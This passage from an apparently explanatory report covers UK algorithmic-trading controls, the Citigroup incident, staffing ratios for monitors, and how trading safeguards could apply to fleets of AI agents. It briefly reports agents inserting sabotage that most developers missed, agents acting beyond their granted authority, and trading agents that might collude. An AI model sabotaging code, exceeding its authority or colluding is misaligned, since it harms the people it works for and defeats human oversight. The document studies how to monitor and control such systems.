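The PRA expects staff who did not develop the algorithms to review both inventories at least once a year. It also expects everyone who oversees algorithmic trading to have access to them. The draft said the inventories should be "immediately available" to these staff, but the PRA dropped "immediately" from the final version, according to its *Algorithmic trading* (2018). The change may make little difference to an annual review, but someone monitoring trading at night needs to know a runaway algorithm's limits and owner straight away.

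An inventory of controls can also be wrong. According to the PRA's notice on Citigroup, an external review in 2022 found that the firm's inventory listed the wrong threshold for a limit on open orders in its XSOR router. Citigroup's annual review had missed the mistake the year before. Some controls had different names in the inventory and the trading system. The inventory also left out the price and average-daily-volume controls in PTE, the system where the trader entered the $444 billion basket.

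### Two reviews and two letters

The regulators used different evidence each time, and only one of the four exercises has a published sample size.

| Exercise | Firms covered | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FCA review, February 2018 | Principal traders, investment banks and investment managers; number not published | Interviews with traders, developers, control staff and senior managers; firms' development and testing procedures |
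| PRA letter, August 2020 | Firms supervised by the PRA; number not published | The PRA's review of trading controls, then firms' self-assessments |
| FCA letter, August 2023 | Principal trading firms in general | Ordinary supervision and market analysis |
| FCA review, August 2025 | Ten principal trading firms of different sizes | Self-assessments, validation reports, a data request and meetings |

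Principal trading firms earn most of their revenue by trading with their own money. Many are market makers, and some trade at very high speed.

In its August 2020 letter, the PRA criticised the industry's lack of progress, called for more automatic preventive controls and gave firms until 31 March 2021 to assess themselves against its findings. The main public account of the letter is in the PRA's later notice on Citigroup. The PRA did not list the letter in that month's digest of publications (PRA, 2020), which suggests that it sent the letter only to firms.

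Citigroup met the deadline, and the PRA sent its feedback ten months later, on 31 January 2022. The self-assessment listed 59 planned actions but did not address two points in the letter. The PRA had wanted firms to measure how far they relied on automatic preventive controls compared with manual ones, and to use their own past errors and near misses to decide which manual controls to automate first. Without that ranking, a firm can complete dozens of actions before it fixes its most dangerous gap.

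The FCA was more positive about trading firms in its letter of 4 August 2023, *Our supervisory strategy for Principal Trading Firms*. It said that most of them knew the rules and took them seriously, and that it had not traced any recent flash crash to these firms. But it also said, without giving numbers, that some were not familiar enough with the requirements and that a minority needed "a mindset change".

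The FCA told chief executives to discuss the letter with their boards and agree on any action by the end of September. They had no formal duty to report back, according to The TRADE's *Under the spotlight*. The FCA also announced a review of compliance with RTS 6 and published the results two years later.

### What improved after 2018

The FCA concluded in 2025 that self-assessments had improved since 2018 and that most firms understood the rules better. The table compares its findings on the main subjects covered by both reviews.

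| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm inventory | Some firms had only generic descriptions | Most were complete, but some did not name who could operate each algorithm |
| Material changes to algorithms | Firms had difficulty showing what counted as one | Most had a clear definition, but some had not documented it |
| Pre-trade controls | All firms had the main types, but some set limits far above normal trading | All firms had adequate controls, but some had not defined who owned them |
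| Compliance staff | Their ability to challenge traders varied considerably | It still varied, and some had limited ability to challenge |
| Market abuse risks in testing | Some firms considered them only after trading | Some firms still considered them mainly after trading |
| Market abuse surveillance | Some systems were not fit for purpose | Some firms had not invested enough, and some had too few staff for their alerts |

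Pre-trade controls appear to have improved. In 2025 most firms set their limits according to the type of algorithm and the asset class, and many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that failed could not leave the firm. The FCA also found that firms released algorithms cautiously, in stages, and that some began with small pilot trades.

However, the comparison probably overstates how much firms changed. The FCA did its earlier fieldwork before MiFID II took effect in January 2018, so firms did not yet have to meet all the new requirements. The samples also differed. The 2018 review included banks and investment managers, and it found that senior managers' knowledge was weakest at some firms that did not specialise in algorithmic trading. The 2025 review covered only principal trading firms, many of which depend on algorithms for their income. Excluding less specialised firms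 could have improved the results even if no firm had changed.

It also means that the 2025 findings are not direct evidence about banks. A bank like Citigroup, with many desks and older systems that have to work together, may have quite different problems from a firm that only makes markets.

### Staff who could not challenge the traders

The weakness among compliance staff is harder to explain away, because the FCA found it at specialist firms both times. In 2018 the FCA reported that compliance staff at most small algorithmic trading firms took part throughout development but did not necessarily know enough to ask the right questions. At larger firms, they were not always fully involved. In 2025 the FCA found that some compliance staff still lacked the technical knowledge to challenge trading behaviour, and some poorly understood their firm's pre-trade and post-trade controls.

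Suppose an algorithm places orders on both sides of the market and cancels most of them. Its developer tells a compliance officer, correctly, that this is normal for a market maker. An officer who knows only the rulebook has to accept that answer, but one who understands the program could ask what triggers the cancellations. Cancelling sell orders when the market price moves is probably ordinary risk management, but cancelling them whenever one of the algorithm's buy orders has just traded may be market manipulation.

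Some firms in the 2025 review relied more on their risk function for oversight. This may work well for order limits and position sizes, but a risk manager mainly looks at how much the firm could lose, and so may miss a manipulative strategy that is profitable and stays well within every risk limit.

Some inventories didn't name the approved operators, which could also cause problems in an emergency. A UK venue's order records may identify only the algorithm, so the firm would have to check rotas or login records to find out who is running it, possibly while it is still trading.

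The FCA found that investigating market abuse alerts put significant pressure on some firms, where a few staff handled a large volume. Some firms without formal procedures also took longer to investigate and close alerts. The FCA did not publish the number of alerts per person, so readers cannot tell how heavy the workload was.

The FCA published no findings in 2025 on kill switches or on who watched live trading under Article 16 of RTS 6. It may have found nothing worth reporting or focused on other parts of the regulation. Its 2018 report did describe good practice, including dedicated monitoring teams that received visual and audible alerts when trading reached, for example, 50% and 80% of a limit.

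### What ten firms can show

The FCA did not name the ten firms or explain how it chose them. It also rarely gave numbers, so "some firms" could mean two or five. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's response to a freedom of information request, provides one of the few later figures. It shows that the FCA used attestations with two firms, in which a senior person confirms in writing that the firm has done, or will do, what the regulator asked. The FCA gave feedback to all ten firms, so the two attestations presumably concerned problems it considered more serious or wanted someone to answer for personally.

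The review started with the firms' own self-assessments. The FCA checked them against other evidence and met firms to discuss areas it wanted to examine further. But it chose those areas after reading the self-assessments, so a firm that wrote convincingly about a weak control might have avoided closer questions about it.

The FCA has not published how many algorithms the ten firms ran or how many people monitored them. It released its data request as an annex to the freedom of information response, but the response does not indicate whether the questions covered either number. ESMA's 2024 review of pre-trade controls did not provide these figures either.

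Another response, the FCA's *Information on algorithmic traders* (2026), gives a total of 1,575 people registered with the regulator as an "algorithmic trader". This total can't be used as a count of human supervisors, because the response does not give the number who watch live trading. There is also no matching count of algorithms. The published figures would be consistent with about 16,000 algorithms, if each person were responsible for 10, or with 630,000, if each were responsible for 400 like the desk in the earlier example.

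### Whether a documented control works

Both regulators treat documentation as necessary but not as proof that a control works. The FCA said in 2018 that a firm would struggle to show that its controls worked if it applied the same broad limits to many strategies and set them well above normal trading levels.

It also distinguished basic versions of each control from better ones. A basic message limit covers the whole trading day, while a better one covers a shorter period, such as 15 minutes. Suppose a firm sends 200,000 messages at an even pace over eight hours and sets its daily limit at twice that number. Halfway through the day, a faulty program starts sending 1,000 messages a second. The firm has 300,000 messages left under its limit, so the program runs for five minutes before the limit stops it. A limit of twice the normal volume for each 15-minute period, or 12,500 messages, would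 have stopped it within 20 seconds. With either version, the firm could truthfully write in its self-assessment that it had a message limit.

In SS5/18, the PRA expects firms to test the design and implementation of their risk controls before using them and periodically afterwards. People who did not write the code should do the testing. Firms should test whether their kill-switch procedure works and how quickly, and the written procedure should identify who may restart trading.

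A favourable test result can still mislead a firm. According to the PRA, Citigroup's internal auditors examined its Electronic Execution desk in November 2020 and judged its monitoring of alerts to be well designed and effective. In May 2022 the same desk failed to act on 284 alerts while covering for another team. The auditors may have been right about the desk's usual work with client orders, but the firm also needed to know how the desk would cope with unfamiliar orders at short notice.

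For higher-risk cases, UK regulators can order a review by an independent expert, called a "skilled person". In November 2021, the PRA told Citigroup to commission one on the technology behind its high-frequency trading. Such a review goes much deeper than reading a self-assessment, but it is too slow and expensive to use on every firm every year.

An unannounced drill would require fewer resources. A supervisor could phone a firm during trading hours, pick an algorithm from its inventory and ask to speak to the person running it. That person would have to state the algorithm's limits and show, in a test environment, how to cancel its orders. The FCA's published account of the 2025 review does not mention any such drill, so the FCA probably based its finding that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls more on what firms documented and explained than on what supervisors saw working.

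## How many algorithms one person can supervise

Article 3 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to employ "a sufficient number of staff" with the skills to run and monitor their algorithms, but does not specify how many that is. These staff need technical knowledge of the firm's systems, how to monitor and test them, its trading strategies and its legal obligations. The firm must specify the skills they need, keep those skills up to date through training and evaluate them regularly. Its risk and compliance staff must also be able to follow up automatic alerts and have the authority to challenge the people responsible for the algorithms.

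Article 3 does not limit how many algorithms one person may watch. Under the preamble to RTS 6, a firm should reduce its dependence on any single person or unit, which counts against leaving one person to monitor a whole desk. But the firm may also consider "a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure" when staff act on alerts, so cost can play some part in how many people it puts on a shift.

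It may well be true, as is commonly claimed, that a few people at a large trading firm watch thousands of strategies, but no regulator, exchange or trading firm appears to have published a count that supports this. Firms should have the numbers. Under Annex I of RTS 6, they must consider in their annual self-assessment how many algorithms they run in parallel and how many traders and other staff they employ. A regulator could quickly work out a ratio from these self-assessments and the firms' inventories, but firms don't have to publish either.

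### Calculating the workload

Without a published ratio, a firm can instead calculate how busy a monitor would be. If one person watches *n* algorithms, each raises *r* alerts an hour, and each alert takes *h* hours to handle, the share of the person's time spent on alerts, called utilisation, is *n* × *r* × *h*.

Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem since the early 2000s. They use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can effectively operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is roughly how long a person must spend on it before leaving it alone again.

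Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

The two formulas fit together, because fan-out is the number of machines at which utilisation reaches 100%.

The London desk in the earlier example has 400 algorithms. If each algorithm raises an alert once every two working days, or every 960 minutes, and someone needs two minutes to deal with it, the neglect time is 958 minutes and the fan-out is 960 ÷ 2, or 480. In theory, one person can supervise the whole desk, but handling alerts would fill 83% of that person's working day.

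That workload is probably too high for one person. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, one person could watch 336 of these algorithms, so the desk would need a second person to monitor them. This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

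| Each algorithm raises an alert | Time to handle an alert | Fan-out | Algorithms per person at 70% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two days | 2 minutes | 480 | 336 |
| Every two days | 10 minutes | 96 | 67 |
| Every day | 2 minutes | 240 | 168 |
| Every half hour | 2 minutes | 15 | 10 |

The basic formula also assumes that a person attends to each machine immediately. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to it:

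Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each alert on the London desk waits two minutes before anyone looks at it, the fan-out falls from 480 to about 240.

Waits also get longer as the monitor gets busier. If alerts arrive independently and at random, and each takes exactly *h* to handle, queueing theory gives an average wait of *u* × *h* ÷ [2(1 − *u*)], where *u* is the utilisation. An alert would wait 43 seconds on average if one person watched 200 of the desk's algorithms, two minutes and 20 seconds with 336, and five minutes with all 400.

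Even in 43 seconds, the earlier runaway algorithm would send about 8,600 orders, and no plausible staffing level solves that.

### Why 284 alerts can be one event

These calculations assume that alerts are independent, and in a serious incident they usually aren't. One broken price feed can disrupt a hundred algorithms in the same second. If the London desk's 200 daily alerts all arrived at 10 a.m., the monitor's utilisation over the day would still be 83%, but the last alert would wait more than six and a half hours.

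In May 2022, 284 alerts about one Citigroup trader's orders reached a monitoring screen within six seconds. At five seconds per alert, barely enough time to read one, a single person would need almost 24 minutes to get through them. The trader cancelled the orders in just under 14 minutes, by which time that person would have reached about the 165th alert.

A second person would have cut the time needed to clear the list from 24 minutes to 12. Clearing it within a minute would have taken 24 people, several of whom might then have phoned the same trader. Grouping the alerts by trader on the screen would have removed most of the list and shown staff that one person was selling $189 billion of shares.

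Grouping alerts is hard because nobody knows the cause of an incident in its first minute. Grouping by trader works well for a typing error but would scatter the alerts from a failed price feed across everyone who used it. A better screen would let staff group alerts by trader, algorithm, share or data source, and show a count and total value for each group. It should also keep individual alerts easy to open, in case a group of 283 apparently harmless alerts includes a serious one.

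Staff then have to decide which group to deal with first. A recent result about AI agents suggests that a severity score for each alert may not be enough. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. It proves that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone gives the best order in general, because answering one agent's question delays the others. The paper's method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. On simulated tasks, it reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so the scheduling result doesn't account for tired or confused staff.

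### Experiments on watching and responding

A monitor's attention also varies over a shift, which the formulas ignore. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one small step a second, and to press a key whenever it took a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

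Alerts should make this easier, since staff no longer have to spot the signal themselves, but people learn how far to trust an alarm. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues interrupted participants in a demanding task with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, depending on the group. Most participants responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as they expected to be genuine. A trader who treated warnings from the hypothetical €5 million order limit in the same way would respond to about one in 401.

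People can also miss more failures when automation behaves consistently. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines. Participants caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. They did much better when watching the engines was their only job. An algorithm that has behaved the same way for five years may therefore get very little attention, especially from a trader with other work to do. A firm could counter this by inserting test faults at unpredictable times.

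The experiment by Cummings and Mitchell is probably the closest to monitoring a trading desk. Their operators supervised four simulated drones, which mostly flew themselves but sometimes needed a new plan. Accounting for waiting times cut the estimate of how many drones one person could handle by up to 67%, mainly because operators didn't realise a drone needed them. Even when the drones were highly automated and operators dealt only with exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%. If the same reductions applied to the London desk, its theoretical fan-out of 480 would drop to between 158 and 307.

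Nobody appears to have tested whether they apply. Fan-outs in robotics are also tiny by comparison. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for search-and-rescue robots that could plan their own actions and 1.66 for robots that could not. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators thought they could manage 7.54 drones with an advisory program and 6.83 without it, which measures confidence more than capacity. A robot in a collapsed building needs help far more often than a working trading algorithm does, so these numbers can't serve as limits for a trading desk. The finding that people fail to notice when a machine needs their help seems much more likely to apply to trading.

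### People supervising several AI agents

Researchers can now also study software developers, who supervise AI agents that write code. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers two projects, each with six coding tasks and 20 minutes to work on them. The developers used ordinary tools for one project, and for the other they also had a planning tool and a dashboard that showed which agents were waiting for them.

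The extra tools raised the average number of completed tasks from 4.19 to 5.69. The number of agents each developer ran at the busiest moment rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the number they said they would be comfortable supervising rose from 2.56 to 4.00. But the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong, and they didn't have to review the code. The experiment therefore measured how many agents a person can keep busy, which is probably more than a person can check. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28.6% of OpenAI employees who used Codex, the company's coding agent, already had five or more agents running at once at some point in a week in June 2026. About two-thirds of Codex users outside the company never ran two at once that week.

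The results are worst for checking. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected their coding agents' output, but they often never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. The number of defects they found varied substantially between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same. Long and colleagues also cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage inserted by an agent. Even with an explicit warning on the screen, 56% accepted the malicious code.

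Better agents do not necessarily need less supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At two minutes per review, 1,000 cases would take about 13 hours of human time for the first system and just under 10 for the second. A firm that chose between them on accuracy alone could hire too few reviewers.

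All these studies concern short or fairly simple work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examined 17 developers, most of them at one company. Their tasks were small enough that they could check the agent's result afterwards instead of watching it live. A trading monitor can't wait for the result, because by then the orders may have traded.

RTS 6 also divides the labour differently, giving the independent check to a second person who doesn't have to get the trading done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user of an AI agent has to do both jobs, pursuing their own goal while approving the agent's actions and judging whether they are accurate and safe. Parasuraman's participants were in a similar position and missed most of the failures.

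### A fixed cap

A regulator could replace "sufficient" with a number, such as a limit of 50 algorithms per person at once. An inspector could check this cap against a staff rota and an inventory of algorithms before anything went wrong. A cap would also protect monitoring staff when budgets are tight. Citigroup left a monitoring post vacant for a year, and under a vague standard it is hard to say when an understaffed team breaks the law.

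The number of algorithms is a poor measure of a supervisor's workload. In the table above, the number that the same person can properly supervise ranges from 10 to 336. The count also depends on what a firm treats as one algorithm. Under the PRA's approach to regional versions, a program that runs in four regions counts as four algorithms, although one fault in the shared code would affect them all. A firm could respond to the cap by merging several small programs into a large one, which would lower the count but might make the trading harder to understand.

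A cap on algorithms per person would not have helped at Citigroup either. All 284 alerts came from one trader using one type of algorithm, so the covering desk would have complied even with a limit of one.

### A response time that firms must prove

Besides the existing deadline for alerts, a regulator could set one for the human response and require firms to test whether monitors meet it. For example, a monitor might have to open an alert, identify the algorithm and stop it within 60 seconds. The firm could then assign each monitor any number of algorithms, as long as the monitor kept passing the test.

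This measures what a supervisor wants to know, and it works equally well for a desk with ten algorithms that need frequent attention and one with 300 that rarely need any. The drills would need to include bad cases, such as 284 alerts at once, a bank holiday with a covering team, or the last hour of a night shift. Olsen and Goodrich describe a method that firms could adapt, in which robots are added until the person's overall performance stops improving. A firm could do the same with algorithms in a test environment and set its limit well below that point.

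It takes many drills to show that a monitor rarely fails. If a monitor passes 20 out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Getting that upper limit below 5% takes about 60 drills without a failure. A team could pool its results, though this could hide one weak member.

The more serious objection is that a fast response can be wrong. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were active and confident but still missed defects. A monitor who has to react within 60 seconds may learn to acknowledge every alert quickly, or to stop every algorithm that raises one, and both habits would meet the time limit. Firms might also raise their alert thresholds so that staff get fewer alerts. The test therefore has to include false alarms and score the decision as well as the response time.

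A standard that tests supervisors fits the existing law better than a cap on how many algorithms each one can supervise. Article 3 of RTS 6 already requires staff to have the skills to follow up alerts, and a drill tests those skills directly. An inspector could ask for the results without any change to the regulation.

### Fewer demands on people

The remaining option is to keep the same number of staff and strengthen the automatic limits. A hard block on the total value of the basket would have stopped Citigroup's orders before the first alert. Unlike a person's attention, automatic limits don't weaken in the second half hour of monitoring. Once a throttle has stopped a faulty algorithm, it also matters much less whether the monitor responds in one minute or ten. In the fan-out formula, the limit increases the time an algorithm can safely be left unattended, so each person can supervise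 more algorithms.

Olsen and Goodrich warn that a designer can make a robot easier to neglect simply by slowing it down. The slower robot takes longer to get into trouble, but it also gets less done. Tight limits on trading algorithms have a similar drawback, and they also create work, because someone has to investigate every time a throttle trips.

Limits also catch only the faults that someone anticipated. If limits handle all the ordinary faults, staff are left with rare and unfamiliar ones that come after long uneventful stretches, when people are worst at monitoring. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people overseeing automated systems may eventually lose the skills they need, and that this can happen unnoticed, well before anything fails. A firm that relies mainly on limits may therefore need more drills than one whose staff deal with real faults every week.

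## Applying the trading rules to fleets of AI agents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Supervising them would take about 90 people on every shift if each person could supervise 336 agents, the highest estimate for the London trading desk, and 3,000 people if each could supervise 10, the lowest estimate.

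Agents are also working for longer without a person. In the longest sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the time it worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary on a CFA UK forum. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research can keep pace as AI automates more of it, and propose metrics to track this.

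A Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey found that 52% of financial firms already used agentic AI, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. That figure counts a firm with one agent the same as a firm with thousands. In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

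### Agents that trade

An AI agent that decides when to sell a share, or how many to sell, is a trading algorithm under EU law, so every duty in RTS 6 applies to it. A firm could therefore bring a research agent under RTS 6 by giving it permission to place the orders it used to recommend.

The duty to retest an algorithm after a material change is harder to apply to an AI model that recalibrates itself every night, because each night's change may be too small to count as material. ESMA wants firms to manage the risk that small changes add up. If each recalibration raises an algorithm's average order size by 1%, its orders will be about twice as large after 70 nights. A firm that compares each version only with the previous night's will see nothing unusual, so it should also compare each version with the last one it fully tested.

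RTS 6 also requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable, and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. It does not specify how detailed the explanation must be, so what would suffice for a large language model is open to dispute. ESMA also expects national regulators to check how firms take AI into account in their annual self-assessments.

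### Human oversight under the AI Act

Outside trading, the closest European counterpart to these duties is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

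A "safe state" is a stricter standard than cancelling open orders and is closer to the RTS 6 duty to shut down without causing disorder. Article 14 is otherwise less strict. It sets no deadline for alerts, and it generally requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

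Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

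Even then, most fleets of office agents would fall outside Article 14, which covers high-risk uses such as deciding who gets a loan but not routine tasks such as ordering stationery. ESMA points out that the list of high-risk uses, which currently leaves out algorithmic trading, is subject to annual review.

### What financial regulators have said about agents

American regulators have not changed their rules. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, told a conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He added that having accountable people would matter even more with agents.

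FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance for 2026, warns that agents may act beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems, track their actions and restrict what they can do, and where to put a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves an agent's work. A firm does not break a rule merely by ignoring these suggestions, but a broker whose agent sends orders to an exchange must still comply with the market access rule.

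FINRA has also asked firms what they are doing with agents. In a January 2026 FINRA blog post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert describes six types of agents that firms were beginning to explore, including one that executes trades and another that monitors trading for signs of manipulation. He says the industry is moving into "early practical deployment" but gives no numbers.

In the UK, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in AI on 19 October 2026, based on what it had seen in firms' testing. It found that many firms still invested too little in governance, and that some had added it only after deploying a system or had not adapted their monitoring as the system changed. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA expects human oversight, triggers for escalating problems, and senior managers personally accountable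 for AI systems. It also said firms must report significant AI failures and near misses.

In a further statement in November, specifically on agents, the FCA confirmed that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company built the system, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The FCA also told firms to prepare for customers who send their own agents. A bank would need to establish that it was dealing with an agent, what the customer had consented to, and what the agent was allowed to do. This could become common, since FCA research for the Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance, suggests that about a fifth of UK adults may be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they set (summarised in Lewis Silkin, 2026).

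The Bank of England has become more worried about AI in financial markets. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI at that point (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By June 2026 Breeden was saying that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a person to check every action was unlikely to be realistic. In November Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks later, said that recent incidents had shown how hard it was to control both single agents and groups of them.

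Breeden's view is compatible with FINRA's. FINRA asks firms to decide *where* a person should be in the loop, so it assumes that some actions will go ahead without one.

### Trading controls as a model

Breeden also asked whether AI agents in financial markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". She is concerned that agents at different firms may respond in the same way to the same event. If a hundred agents all sell after one piece of news, the price falls, and the fall may prompt them to sell again. This could happen even if each firm is using its agent properly and within its limits. A firm's kill switch removes only that firm's orders, so Breeden is considering a measure that could limit or stop trading across the whole market. The Bank has not proposed a rule, but it is studying the problem with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank,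 using simulations to find out which design features lead agents to herd.

In a May 2024 speech about AI trading algorithms, Hall argued for controls inside the firm. He said the algorithms needed internal stop limits and outside human oversight with a kill switch, and that "the buck stops with the manager", as it does on a human trading desk. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* notes that these were his personal views.

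Hall's reason for holding the manager responsible would apply well beyond trading. A manager who uses a highly complex system has chosen it over a simpler one, and so is responsible for any problem the added complexity causes. For instance, a company could reorder printer paper with a short program that buys ten boxes whenever stock runs low. If it uses an AI agent instead, and the agent misreads a supplier's email and buys a thousand boxes, the manager cannot excuse the mistake by saying that such agents are unpredictable.

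A member of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group drawn from finance, technology and universities, suggested that consumer finance agents which drive customers' behaviour at scale need stronger controls, including a kill switch (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). If a popular agent told a million customers to move their savings on the same afternoon, their banks might struggle to pay out the money. Stopping the agent would be much faster than stopping each customer's transfer separately.

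### Matching each duty to agents

Pre-trade limits are the easiest trading control to apply to AI agents. A company can cap what an agent spends, which systems and records it can use, how many actions it takes in a minute, and how often it repeats one. The limits should sit outside the agent, for example in the payment system, so that a fault in the agent cannot remove them. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the Mills Review similarly concluded that firms need controls around both the model and the system in which it operates. The SEC's approach to counting orders is also useful. If an agent books a €300 hotel room, payable on arrival, the booking should count towards the agent's limit immediately, because the company is already committed to paying.

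Coding agents have something like a soft block, because they can ask the user to approve an action before they take it. But experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than new users, and they also interrupt the agent more often. This suggests that people who know an agent well stop checking each step and instead watch for problems, much as a trader watches an algorithm.

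The requirement for an independent second watcher seems to be the least adopted of the trading duties. FINRA's list of considerations doesn't mention one, and a developer who runs five coding agents normally supervises them alone. The FCA praised a firm whose independent ethics panel reviewed proposed uses of AI, but that review took place before deployment, before any fault could appear in live use.

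Users can generally interrupt a single agent, but stopping a fleet takes more planning, because someone must decide in advance who may do it, in what circumstances, and what happens to unfinished work. The safest order of steps resembles the one for trading. Staff would first withdraw the agents' passwords and payment permissions so nothing new can go out, then stop the agents, and finally deal with the orders and messages already sent.

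No standard identifier yet links an AI agent to a person as CME's operator ID does. The FCA plans to work with the industry and AI companies on a framework for agent identity and delegated authority, but has not published one. A company with many agents would want one code for the person on duty, as CME requires, and another for the agent, so that it could reach the person quickly and later trace everything the agent did.

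Inventories are more common, at least in finance. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since 2024, expects the UK's larger banks to keep an inventory of the models they use. But a model inventory could list 200 agents as a single entry if they run on the same model, even if their instructions and permissions differ. An inventory of agents would need to record those differences. Where a platform starts and ends thousands of agents a day, listing each by hand would be pointless, so the inventory could list each type of agent with its owner, its permissions and the maximum number that may run at once.

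The Senior Managers and Certification Regime already requires UK financial firms to name a responsible manager. An ordinary company that uses agents to buy supplies or answer emails has no equivalent duty, but it can still put someone in charge of them.

### An office manager with 200 purchasing agents

Suppose a company has 200 branches and gives each one an AI agent that buys its office supplies. Each agent places five orders a day, worth €80 on average, for a total of 1,000 orders and €80,000 a day. One office manager is responsible for all the agents. If she spent a minute approving each order, she would need nearly 17 hours a day, so she adopts controls like those used in trading instead.

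| Trading duty | The office manager's version |
|---|---|
| Hard block | No order above €1,000 |
| Soft block | Orders above €500 wait for her approval |
| Running totals | €2,000 a day for each agent; €120,000 a day for all 200 |
| Permissions | Approved suppliers only; no changes to suppliers' bank details |
| Throttle | An agent stops after three orders for the same item in a day |
| Two watchers | The office manager and a colleague in finance who does not report to her |
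| Alerts | Sent to both people at once, grouped by supplier, with a count and total value |
| Stop command | Either person can stop one agent, all orders to one supplier, or all 200 agents |
| Identifier | The agent's number and the name of the manager on duty, on every order |

For agents, the soft block has to send its warning to a person instead. Retyping an order's details may alert a trader to an extra zero, but an agent could instantly re-enter the wrong number without noticing the mistake. If 2% of orders exceed €500, the manager gets 20 warnings a day, which take her an hour at three minutes each.

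The total for all 200 agents matters because together they could spend €400,000 a day, five times the usual amount, without any agent exceeding its own limit. Citigroup's European desk had a similar gap in its limits on baskets.

A supplier's website stops confirming orders at 10 a.m., while sixty agents are each trying to buy €80 of printer toner from it. The supplier still receives every order, but each agent treats its order as failed and tries again every minute, so together they spend €4,800 a minute.

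The throttle stops all 60 after their third order. By then they have placed 180 orders worth €14,400, of which €9,600 is unwanted. Without the throttle, the fleet's daily spending limit would be the next to trigger. If the agents had spent €20,000 by 10 a.m., this limit would stop them after about 21 minutes, when they had spent another €100,000. It would also prevent the other 140 agents from buying anything for the rest of the day.

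The manager and her colleague each receive one alert, which lists 60 agents, one supplier and 180 orders. Either of them can block further orders to that supplier and leave the other agents running. Somebody then has to phone the supplier and cancel the 120 duplicates before they ship, just as a trading firm would have to close its unwanted positions. If the manager restarts the 60 agents before the website is working again, each could place another three orders.

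Her policy could let people use the stop command freely, because a morning without stationery orders would do the company little harm. She should state in it that nobody will be criticised for stopping the agents unnecessarily, and name a deputy to cover her holidays who has practised using the command. If the agents also booked travel, she would need to be more careful, since stopping one halfway through a booking could leave an employee with a flight and no hotel.

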